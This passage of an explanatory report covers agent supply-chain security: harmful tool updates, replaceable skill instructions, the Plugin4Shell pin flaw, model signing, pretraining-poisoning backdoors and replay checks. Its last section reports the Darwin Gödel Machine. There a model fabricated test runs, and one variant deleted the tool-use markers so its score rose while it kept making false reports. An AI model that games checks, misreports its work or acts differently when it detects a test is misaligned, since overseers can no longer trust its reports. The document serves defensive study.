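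The model's response to these descriptions depended heavily on the harness. With GLM-5.3-Flash in both, Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none. The researchers suspect that the agents' built-in prompts affect whether the model treats the added instructions as part of the normal procedure.

The researchers also tried other models and two other tools, one that calculates statistics from a table and one that creates calendar files. Across the whole study, harmful updates succeeded 97.6% of the time, and the agents completed 95.9% of the legitimate tasks. In many of the failures with the statistics tool, the model passed it a badly formatted table, so the tool stopped before it reached the harmful code and the user's task failed too.

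The seven agents ran the new code without checking it. This finding is more useful than the success rate of nearly 100%, because a program that runs will normally do what it was written to do. Some agents asked the user to confirm each call, but that confirmation covered the use of the tool and not the code behind it. The researchers switched to the new versions themselves by reloading the tools, so the study doesn't show how quickly agents in everyday use pick up a harmful update.

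### Three ways to check an update

Kan and colleagues then tested three kinds of defence. The first measures how much a file has changed. An ordinary hash cannot measure this, so the researchers used TLSH, a type of fingerprint that stays similar when files are similar. The verifier calculates a distance *d* between the old and new files and accepts the update only if

*d*(old file, new file) < *t*

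where *t* is a threshold chosen in advance. The three harmful updates had distances of 145, 156 and 233. The researchers compared them with 40 legitimate updates, of which 20 were small edits and 20 added new functions.

| Threshold | Harmful updates refused | Legitimate updates refused |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| 233 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |

The stricter threshold refused every update that added a function. No threshold stopped all three harmful updates and let all the legitimate ones through.

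The results were different for real software. The researchers took 18 file changes from the published histories of an AWS project and a GitHub project that connect agents to outside services. A threshold of 145 would have refused only one of them. But in separate checks on real files, the researchers made harmful versions with distances of only 3 and 9. Most of the files that changed between two releases of the GitHub project had distances between 1 and 14, so a small harmful edit would not have stood out.

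The second defence is to review the code before the update takes effect. Kan and colleagues used the Cisco scanner again, along with SkillFortify, the checker that Bhardwaj proposed, and SkillSpector, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA. They ran the tools on readable code and on code that a protection program had scrambled. Companies use such programs to keep competitors from copying their software, so scrambled code is not in itself a sign of an attack.

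| Scanner | Form of the code | Harmful updates rejected | Legitimate updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco with GLM | Readable | 98.3% | 0 of 100 |
| Cisco with GLM | Protected | 6.7% | 7 of 100 |
| SkillFortify | Readable | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 |
| SkillFortify | Protected | 0 of 3 | 0 of 20 |
| SkillSpector | Readable | 0 of 3 | 0 of 20 |
| SkillSpector | Protected | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 |

The Cisco scanner worked well on readable code, but 85% of the attacks succeeded once the code was protected. It also gave no verdict on two more of the protected legitimate updates, so those updates could not run.

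In this test, SkillFortify and SkillSpector each gave the same answer for every update in a given form, so neither separated good updates from bad ones. By contrast, SkillFortify raised no false alarms in Bhardwaj's own test. This test included only three harmful updates, and the researchers had to repackage the tools as skills for these two scanners, which may have affected the results. Even so, a scanner's published accuracy may not hold for a different kind of package.

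A reviewer also has to read the whole file. In a further test, the Cisco scanner rejected 14 of 15 readable harmful versions when it was given all the code. It rejected none when it was given only the first 2,000 characters, because the harmful code came after that point. The shorter reviews took about 40% less time.

The third defence is to run the new version in isolation and watch what it does. This method detected the unwanted action in all 30 test runs of harmful updates, including those with protected code, and raised no alarms in 30 runs of harmless versions. But it can only detect behaviour that occurs during the test. One harmful version acted only on certain inputs, and the test missed it when those inputs were absent. Another detected the test environment and did nothing there, so it passed all ten test runs, but it carried out the unwanted action in all ten runs under ordinary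 conditions.

Test runs also took longer than code review, averaging 113 seconds each compared with 18, and cost about 0.7 cents in model fees instead of 0.5. The researchers consider this costly for repeated checks, but the sums are small for a company. If it used 50 tools that were each updated weekly, testing every update once would cost about $18 a year and take around 81 hours of computer time. The more serious problem is that nobody knows how many runs, with which inputs, would be enough.

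### A reviewed skill with replaceable instructions

All three checks work only when there is an update to examine. In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated an attack that required no update to the skill. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes how AIR built a skill that contained no harmful code but sent agents to an outside web page for instructions. Every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. AIR then replaced the content at that link.

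AIR had published the skill through a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The attack was a staged test, and the replacement instructions were meant to collect only the user's email address. AIR later said it had "seized control" of the agents, but that describes what an attacker could have done. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from a large figure.

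Pinning the skill to its reviewed hash would not have stopped the attack, because the skill's files had not changed since the review. TUF would also have delivered the skill, because TUF metadata describes the files in the package, not the pages they link to. The false financial adviser on ClawHub relied on the same weakness by fetching its product list from the publisher's server.

The most reliable fix is to copy the linked instructions into the skill, so that the hash covers them and any change requires a new version. A registry could refuse skills that load instructions from elsewhere. That would be reasonable for a skill that explains how to run tests, but it would exclude some useful skills, such as one that always follows the latest version of a company's style guide.

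By design, a tool that runs on its maintainer's server can change after approval. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin can pin the server's address but not what the server sends back. The maintainer can change the responses without changing the plugin, so the change doesn't trigger code review or automated tests.

Attackers can also copy a trustworthy skill and change the copy after it is approved. An unaltered copy will pass the same review as the original, but its updates come from whoever made the copy. The security company Zenity reported in August 2026 on cloned skills that changed later.

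### Plugin4Shell: agents that did not check the pin

In September 2026 AIR reported that pins in four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) did not work even for the files they covered. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

These agents can install plugins from Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. Git identifies each saved version, called a commit, by a 40-character hash. A plugin catalogue can pin a plugin to the hash of the commit that its reviewers approved. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Git also lets people name lines of development, and such a name can look just like a hash. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could use such a name to make an agent install different code. The agent would still report that it had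 installed the approved version, which would mislead any company that kept central records of its agents.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* estimates that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, whether or not they were attacked. According to AIR, an attack required no action from the user, but the attacker did need control of the plugin's repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's account. AIR considers that realistic, citing its own earlier finding that repository takeovers affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents.

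A catalogue's operators could not fully solve the problem, because the mistake was in the agents. The repair is a short step after fetching the code, in which the agent checks which commit it received and stops if it isn't the pinned one. TUF clients already make an equivalent check on every file they download.

The four makers responded differently. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the makers' public pages on 27 September:

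| Agent | Fix | What the maker published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the program for most users |

AIR had told all four companies about the flaw in June. By 18 September none had issued a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier that security teams use to look up known vulnerabilities. GitHub's documentation for Copilot still described pinned plugins as unaffected by changes to the repository's branches.

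The Plugin4Shell fixes ensure that an agent installs the commit it was told to install, but they don't make anyone review the next commit. Kan and colleagues tested versions of Claude Code and Codex released after the fixed ones, and harmful tool updates still ran with the old permissions.

### Signed tool definitions

One proposal for closing the gap is ETDI, which Bhatt, Narajala and Habler introduced in 2025. It extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which many agents connect to tools, by having providers sign each tool's definition. The definition contains the tool's name, its description and the input it accepts, and the model reads it to decide when and how to use the tool. Kan and colleagues list ETDI's other main parts as version tracking and checks on which resources a tool may access.

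Suppose the web shop's team approves version 1 of the database client's definition. If someone later adds an instruction to the description for the model to send customer records elsewhere, the version 1 signature will no longer match. The provider could sign the new text as version 2, but the harness could then prompt the team to approve the change. This would guard against the harmful descriptions in the study, as long as the approver read the new text.

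Signing a tool's definition would not catch the study's more successful attack, which left the name, description and input format unchanged. Detecting that attack would require the signed definition to also include a hash of the tool's code and of the packages it depends on. The developer can compute this hash for a tool on their own machine. For a tool on a remote server, they would have to trust the maintainer's statement about which code is running, or require evidence from secure hardware such as a TPM.

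Kan and colleagues recommend tying each permission to the exact code that somebody examined, so that any change to the code cancels the permission. Since a matching hash does not make code safe, they also recommend limiting what the tool can do while it runs. They did not test this combination. In their experiments, though, a program that tidies text had no need to read password files, place orders or overwrite notes, so a harness that denied it that access would have blocked all three actions, whatever the update contained.

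Limiting access would help less with tools that need broad access, such as the web shop's database client, which has to read customer records. The harness could still restrict which servers the client may contact, making it harder to send the records out.

### Reviewing every update

If permission ends with each change, a person or a system has to grant it again. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) tested an automated system that treats every update as a new submission. They started with 327 harmless skills from a public marketplace and created five kinds of harmful update. These requested more permissions, added harmful instructions, swapped one tool for a more powerful one, brought in a compromised package, or came from someone posing as the publisher.

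Their system first checks who published the update and which outside packages it uses. It then converts the old and new instructions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and flags the update if the two lists are too far apart. The results for updates can be set beside those for the first submission of a skill:

| Check | Harmful versions accepted | Harmless versions rejected |
|---|---|---|
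| First submission, fixed rules only | 52.9% | 0% |
| First submission, rules and an AI reviewer | 7.9% | 20% |
| Every update, rules and a comparison of meaning | 7.5% | 37% |

The review of updates caught 92.5% of the harmful ones, all of which got through when nobody checked. It also rejected more than a third of the harmless updates, often because an author had reorganised the instructions. The harmful updates it missed were mostly subtle additions that barely changed the overall meaning. Like the file-similarity test, this method measures the size of a change, which is a poor guide to whether the change is harmful.

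The effect of a 37% false alarm rate depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 updates are harmful. The system would be expected to flag 9.25 of those 10, along with 37% of the 990 harmless ones, or about 366. The share of flagged updates that are actually harmful would be:

9.25 / (9.25 + 366.3) ≈ 2.5%

A person who checked the flagged updates would find about 40 harmless ones for each harmful one. At 15 minutes each, checking the flagged updates would take 94 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000 updates. But people who see so many false alarms may start approving updates without reading them carefully.

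An attacker could also spread a harmful change over several updates. If the system compares each version only with the one before, each change may be small enough to pass. Comparing each version with the first approved one would expose the gradual change, but it would also flag harmless skills that have changed a lot since then. Badhe and Tiwari did not study such long version histories.

Outside AI, the website software WordPress now reviews plugin updates in this way. It began automatically checking new releases and blocking high-risk ones after somebody caught a backdoor before it reached users, according to The Hacker News' *WordPress Adds Automated Plugin Reviews to Block High-Risk Updates Before Distribution* (2026). Two months later, WordPress stopped backdoored releases of six plugins, according to The Hacker News' *WordPress Blocks Six Backdoored WP Connect Plugins Before Malicious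 Releases Go Live* (2026).

Those cases show that a central review can stop real attacks before anyone installs the update. We can't tell from them how many harmful releases passed review or how many legitimate ones it delayed. A registry of agent skills could review the packages it distributes in the same way, but it couldn't inspect a replaced web page or a change on a tool maintainer's server.

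### How long to hold back an update

The team has to stay on the old version until a review is finished. During that time, the pin blocks security fixes as well as attacks. This has the same effect as a freeze attack, except that the team can end it whenever it chooses.

Suppose a tool has four security fixes a year, each for a flaw that becomes public when the fix appears. If the team reviews updates once a month, each fix waits 15 days on average, so the tool has a publicly known flaw for about 60 days a year. The table compares monthly review with waiting a fixed time after each release. Its examples are the hijacked release of Cline, which was available for about eight hours, and that of Amazon Q, which was available for between two days and a week.

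| Policy | Avoids the Cline release? | Avoids the Amazon Q release? | Days a year with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install at once | No | No | 0 |
| Wait one day | Yes | No | 4 |
| Wait one week | Yes | Yes | 28 |
| Review monthly | Probably | Probably | 60 |

Monthly review is rated "probably" because the publisher would usually have withdrawn a bad version before the team looked at it, but one released just before the review might still get through. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime, as StepSecurity did with the Cline release. A bad version that stays inactive for a month could outlast any of these waiting periods.

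A team could make an exception for security fixes and install them immediately. Attackers would then have a reason to label malicious updates as urgent fixes, so the team would need confirmation from someone other than the publisher, such as an entry in the CVE catalogue. This exception would not have helped with Plugin4Shell. A team that had pinned Claude Code itself to a version from early June would have kept the faulty pin check, and neither the release notes nor a CVE entry would have shown that the update was urgent.

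## Model updates: signed weights and models run by a provider

Delaying a tool update gives people time to read the new code. Delay helps less with a new model, because its weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Yet a new model can change how an agent behaves in every task, even if the agent's harness, tools and skills stay the same.

The agent's operator, the team or company that runs the agent, can download a new model's weights and run them on its own machines, which lets it check the files. If it instead sends requests to a provider that runs the model, it sees little more than the model's name.

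### Signing a model's files

A downloaded model is a folder. Besides the weights, it usually contains settings, a tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces the model can process) and a template that arranges instructions and messages. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS, covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and Sigstore's *model_signing* documents the software that most users would run. Together they work as follows:

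1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. Before loading the model, the operator's verifier checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
5. The verifier hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. If anything differs, the operator should not load the model.

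Publishers can sign models with Sigstore, a certificate, or an ordinary key. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing library in April 2025, and OpenSSF formalised the signing format, which is at version 1.0, that June. The library reached version 1.1.1 in October 2025, although Sigstore still classes it as alpha software (*model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025).

The largest adopter is NVIDIA, which signs every model in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. NVIDIA also uses the format for agent skills. IBM also signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026) lists Red Hat's version as a technology preview. OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models when their authors upload them to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data.

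Operators will probably check signatures less often than publishers create them, because checking takes more effort. NVIDIA's software automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads, but to verify the signature, a user must find the right version, download the signature and certificate, and run a separate command. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes an automatic check for KServe, an open-source system for running models. Hashing the files of a 140 GB model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, compared with 53% for hashing them afterwards.

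Kliukovkin points out that signatures alone don't prevent rollback attacks on models or stop an attacker who controls the storage from supplying a different model by the same publisher. The proposal would check the model's name and, where possible, its version, but leaves protection against old versions as an open question. An operator could get that protection by listing the model's files in TUF metadata.

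### Files the signature does not cover

OMS can cover a whole folder, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that many publishers sign the weights and leave out templates and other supporting files. An attacker can then change the text that reaches the model without touching a signed file. Signing and checking the whole folder would prevent this attack.

Many people also run a quantized copy of a model instead of the file the developer signed. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely, for example in about 4 bits instead of 16, so that it fits on a cheaper computer. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy. Its hash differs from the original's, so the developer's signature cannot verify it.

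Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate its files exactly from the original models. In a trial with four of the collections, they recreated seven of eight files after working out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem, but a signature from whoever made the copy would not, because someone who had inserted a backdoor could also sign the result.

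### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also influence a model before anyone signs it. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish poisoned documents there, written to teach the model a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many such documents an attacker would need. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text and trained each combination three times. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

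With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not dilute the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (pieces of words), so their share of the largest model's training text was:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An attacker who had to control a fixed percentage of the training text would need more documents for larger models. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attack becomes easier as developers collect more text. But the study covers only simple backdoors. One makes the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor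 that made the model switch languages.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and whether the backdoor survives later training. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this later training, and when the trigger was present, the agents could run a command of the attacker's choice. Larger models did so more often. The main tests poisoned 0.1% of the training text, a far larger share than in the 2025 study, though the attack sometimes worked with much less.

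Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning: the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

Later training can sometimes deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning stage, and later clean training on human preferences deactivated it. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a similar training stage had almost no effect. The two studies planted different behaviours at different stages, so neither shows what would happen in a large commercial model.

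A developer who unknowingly trains a model on poisoned text will still sign it, and every hash will match, just as the malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance. Maruseac and colleagues say OpenSSF is working on adding details such as training data sources to the signed information. If researchers later discovered that a source was poisoned, operators could use those details to find the affected models, much as they use an SBOM to find a faulty component.

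### Why comparing weights says little

When the web shop's agent adds a line to run_tests.sh, a reviewer can compare the two versions and see that the new line skips a test. Training can change almost every weight in a model by a small amount. For a model with 4 billion weights, a reviewer who looked at one change per second would need about 127 years. Even then, the reviewer wouldn't know what the changes did, because a model's behaviour depends on many weights acting together.

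*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains a system to answer questions, in plain language, about how a modified model differs from the original. The tests mostly used simple changes that the researchers had made themselves, so they knew the right answers. An operator with a new commercial model has no known answers to check the system against.

Other methods compare the models' internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, warns that these methods can report a feature as unique to one model when both have it. It recommends treating each reported difference as a hypothesis to test.

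It is often easier to give both models the same prompts and compare their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) did this for two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found differences that Google had not documented. The newer release used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, which could break a harness built for plain text. Comparing answers requires no access to the weights, so a provider's customers can do it too. However, it cannot find a backdoor unless one of the prompts contains the trigger.

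### What a provider's model name guarantees

Specifying a model by its full name, which may include a release date, is a form of pinning. It is more like pinning a package to "version 1.2" than pinning it to a hash, because the customer has no file to hash and must trust the provider to keep serving the same model under that name.

Anthropic's commitment for recent Claude models covers the weights, but an agent's behaviour can change even if the provider keeps that promise. The provider might still change the software or hardware that runs the model, the hidden instructions it adds, or the filters that block certain requests. Customers can see the effects of such changes in the model's answers but cannot inspect the changes themselves.

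A pin to a provider's model also has an end date. Providers retire old models to free hardware for newer ones, usually on a date announced in advance. After that, requests to the old name may fail or go to another model. A pinned package, by contrast, keeps working as long as the team has a copy.

### Credentials that depend on the model and tools

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) proposes tying an agent's credentials to the model and tools it uses. A certificate names the model's provider, identifier and version. It also contains a hash of the agent's tool list, which includes each tool's version, permissions and code hash. Whenever the agent requests access, a verifier hashes its current tool list. If the agent has gained a tool or a tool's code has changed, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation approves the new set.

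This would close much of the tool update gap for tools whose code is available. For a closed tool, the certificate covers only the public description, so the maintainer could change the code without being detected. The certificate identifies the model only by name. In one test, comparing names revealed that an agent was using Claude Haiku 4.5 when its certificate specified Claude Sonnet 4, but this check would miss an agent that reported the wrong name.

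Zhou proposes using replay to detect a false name. The verifier resends a recorded input to the declared model and compares the new answer with the recorded one. The simplest measure is the share of character positions where the two answers match. The comparison works only if the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the verifier has to fix the settings that normally add randomness.

Zhou tested nine models from seven providers with those settings. Two answers from the same model matched at 53.8% of positions on average, compared with 11.4% for answers from different models. The same-model average ranged from 16.9% for Kimi K2.5 to 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reported figures imply that, for a single comparison at the best threshold, the average of the false-alarm and missed-substitution rates was about 21%. Zhou reports 5,400 requests, but nine models, 100 prompts and ten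 repetitions would require 9,000.

Replaying several prompts gives a clearer result. Zhou fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights to contain backdoors, then tried to pass them off as the originals. Replay detected about 99% of the substitutions with as few as ten prompts. However, the altered models were easy to detect because their answers matched the originals' at only 5.7% of positions, a lower rate than for unrelated models. Zhou acknowledges that a more careful attacker might produce a closer imitation.

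The paper also calculates what an operator can conclude if a model passes every one of *n* randomly chosen prompts. With 99% confidence, the share of similar prompts on which it would fail is at most:

1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

For 200 prompts, this limit is 2.3%. A backdoor that appears in one request in a million would be far below it, and ruling that backdoor out would take about 4.6 million prompts. The genuine model must also pass every time. If it has a 99% chance of passing each prompt, it has a 13% chance of passing all 200.

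Replay detects a switch from the declared model to another one. It may miss a backdoor in the declared model itself, because both answers come from the same poisoned weights and may match. Replay through the provider's own service also won't reveal a change that the provider made before both runs. To look for such a change, a customer can save a set of answers when it approves the model, then repeat the prompts later and compare. Secure hardware could give stronger evidence by signing a statement of which model ran, but Zhou notes that most providers' services don't offer this.

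### When a provider retires a pinned model

Suppose the web shop's team has pinned its agent to model A. In January, the provider announces that it will retire A on 31 March and recommends model B. The team has a year of reviews and test results. Those about files remain valid, but the rest are about how A behaved with those files.

| Old result | Does it still apply with model B? |
|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures of skills and tools | Yes, because the files are the same |
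| A person's review of the code in run_tests.sh | Yes, because the script does the same thing whichever model starts it |
| Tests of shop code that A wrote | Yes, because the code has not changed |
| Tests that the harness blocks access to password files | Yes for the routes tested, but B may try others |
| The agent's success rate at fixing bugs | No |
| Tests of whether the agent follows SKILL.md and ignores harmful instructions | No |
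| Tests of notes and rules that A wrote for itself | No, because B may interpret them differently |

Results about an agent's behaviour apply to the combination of model and harness that was tested. Kan and colleagues found that one model's response to harmful tool descriptions depended heavily on the harness, and changing the model could have just as large an effect. When the model changes, any edit the agent made to itself also needs a new test if its release test used only model A.

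The team should run both models on the same tasks while A is still available. Suppose A completes 180 of 200 tasks and B completes 184. B may still have failed ten tasks that A completed, while completing fourteen that A failed. The team needs to review those ten failures, since one that deletes customer records could outweigh all fourteen improvements.

Detecting rare failures takes more tests. If B takes no forbidden action in 300 tests, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1% (3 divided by 300). At that rate, an agent that does 50 tasks a day would take a forbidden action about once every two days. This is a reason to keep the harness's limits in place even when B passes every test.

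The comparison becomes harder if the provider also retires the model that grades the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a new version of a grading model may weigh qualities such as evidence and originality differently. Two answers that both scored 7 under the old grader might score 8 and 5 under the new one, so no formula can convert old scores into new ones. The team can have the new grader score A's saved answers alongside B's, but if it saved only the scores, it must run A again before 31 March.

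Under Zhou's scheme, switching from A to B would invalidate the agent's certificate, because B has a different name, and somebody would have to approve the new combination. Once the provider shut A down, an auditor could no longer replay its old answers.

After the deadline, the team also cannot restore A, as it could if it had downloaded A's weights and had the hardware to run them. If B turns out in April to mishandle refunds, the team would have to fix the harness around B, move to a third model or do the work by hand. Testing a third model before the end of March would take extra time, but it would give the team something to switch to.

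## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the Python code around its AI model but leaves the model fixed. People can inspect these code changes much more easily than a new set of model weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) ran the system for about two weeks in their main experiment and recorded its changes. In a separate experiment, one version got a perfect score by disabling the test it was supposed to pass.

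### Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof

The name refers to an older, theoretical design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function that measures success. It then searches for a proof that:

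expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of keeping the current code

The right-hand side includes the chance that the current code would find something better later, so the program does not automatically take the first small gain. The value of the proof depends on the axioms. If the utility function counted passed tests, the program could prove that a rewrite would pass more tests without proving that it would do better work.

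Schmidhuber acknowledges that, because of Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems, some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, and the machine must ignore them. For coding agents, the more practical obstacle is that nobody has axioms that predict how a language model will respond to a new tool. For example, a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore test rewrites instead of requiring proof that they help.

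### One round of self-modification

The system starts with a single agent that can run commands and edit files. It stores this agent in an archive and then repeats five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants.
2. **Examine a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement.
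3. **Edit the code.** The parent makes the proposed change to a copy of its own code.
4. **Test the result.** The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough, it gets more.
5. **Keep it or discard it.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

In the first step, each agent's chance of selection is proportional to:

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

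An agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no working children gets a weight of 0.047. One that solves 50% and has nine working children gets 0.05, so the system is about equally likely to choose either.

The last step keeps any new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the main run, about half of the 80 new agents met this condition. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have cut off that line of development. The archive is therefore more like a store of experimental drafts than a list of approved releases, and an operator would need a separate, stricter test before using any agent from it.

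Some later systems leave less time for such a test. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Results from 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench, a set of reported problems to fix in real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the scores are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

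On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first one. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The main changes were better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and a step in which the agent attempted a task several times and a model chose the best attempt.

The researchers also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks:

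| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system always edits its best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the second row, the first agent made every edit, and the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain. The remaining third or so depended on agents becoming better at editing themselves. The archive mattered more, since the version without it barely improved.

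The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to select it, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. Such drops are common when selecting the highest of many uncertain scores, because the top score is usually partly due to luck. A release test therefore needs tasks that played no part in the selection.

The gains carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19% for the initial agent. The agent developed on Polyglot gained little more than one percentage point when the researchers switched it to either version of Claude.

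### Limits on the experiment

Every agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit and restricted network access. The agents could edit their own code but not the program that chose parents and maintained the archive. The researchers monitored the changes and did not use the resulting agents for real work.

No person had to approve an edit before the system tested it and added the new agent to the archive. People oversaw the system by watching the run and reading the record, so they would catch a bad edit only after the system had adopted it. Reviewing edits afterward is reasonable in a sandbox, but riskier for an agent with access to a company's customer records.

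### The variant that removed the markers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reported using a tool that it had not used. In one example, it wrote out a command, a list of six passing tests and a summary of the results without running the tests. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, explains that the agent later read its own false log and treated its code as tested.

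The researchers asked the system to reduce these false reports. Their code added markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. The agent lost points if the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool call. The score was averaged over three tasks, with a maximum of 2. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the detection code from them during editing.

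In a run of 150 rounds, variant 96 scored 1.67 with changes that addressed the problem, such as deleting reports of tool calls that had not happened. Variant 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two edits to the original agent, one of which removed the code that wrote the markers. The detector could no longer detect imitations, so the score rose even though the agent still made false reports.

Sakana AI says the researchers caught this because they could trace every change. The paper shows one such edit in detail, and the company says the markers disappeared "in some cases", but neither gives a count. The paper also reports, without figures, that agents exploited the scoring more often when they could see the detection code.

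Sakana AI describes the edit as cheating and sabotage, but the published code doesn't establish why the model made it. The edit replaced the markers with a structured record of the same information: the tool's name, input and result. A comment in the code describes this as a format change, and a programmer might make the same change to tidy up a log. But the instructions had forbidden it, and the comment is only weak evidence that the model's purpose was harmless.

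The record shows that the agent broke an instruction, that its score rose, and that the problem remained. Because the system selects parent agents by score, it would have favoured the edit whatever the reason for it. A defence that relies on detecting bad intentions could therefore miss the same failure when it happens by accident.

### Applying supply-chain checks to the edit

Suppose the researchers had used the methods that protect ordinary software releases. Each would have worked correctly on variant 114:

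| Check | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Hash | Exactly which code the variant contained |
| Signature | That the authorised system had produced it |
| Provenance | Which parent, model and run it came from |
| TUF version number | That its metadata was newer than the previous edition |
| Lineage record | What had changed, and which later variants inherited it |

None of these checks would have rejected the edit, because it came from the right process, arrived intact and was the newest version. Pinning to the parent's hash would have blocked it, but would also have blocked every useful edit.

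The lineage record comes closest to helping because it shows a reviewer the deleted lines. For each variant, it should contain the parent's hash, the full change, the instruction that prompted it, the model's name and the test results. It should also give the version of the scoring program, because a reviewer can't interpret a score of 2 without knowing how it was calculated. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a successor system, stores each variant's code and results in a family tree and compares them across branches to decide what to change next.

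Lineage also helps researchers clean up after a bad edit. If they find a fault in one variant, they can follow the tree to all its descendants, much as they can use an SBOM to find every program with a faulty component. They still have to check each descendant, because a later edit may have removed the fault or rewritten it in another form.

But someone has to check a lineage record to notice a problem in it. Reading 150 changes at 15 minutes each would take 37.5 hours, which a research team could manage for one run. At that rate, a company with 200 agents that each made three edits a day would need 150 hours of reading every day.

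An automatic rule refusing any variant that deleted the marker code would have stopped this edit, but an agent could leave those lines in place and add a new code path that bypassed them. Moving the recording out of the agent's code would be safer.

### Which files the agent must not be able to write

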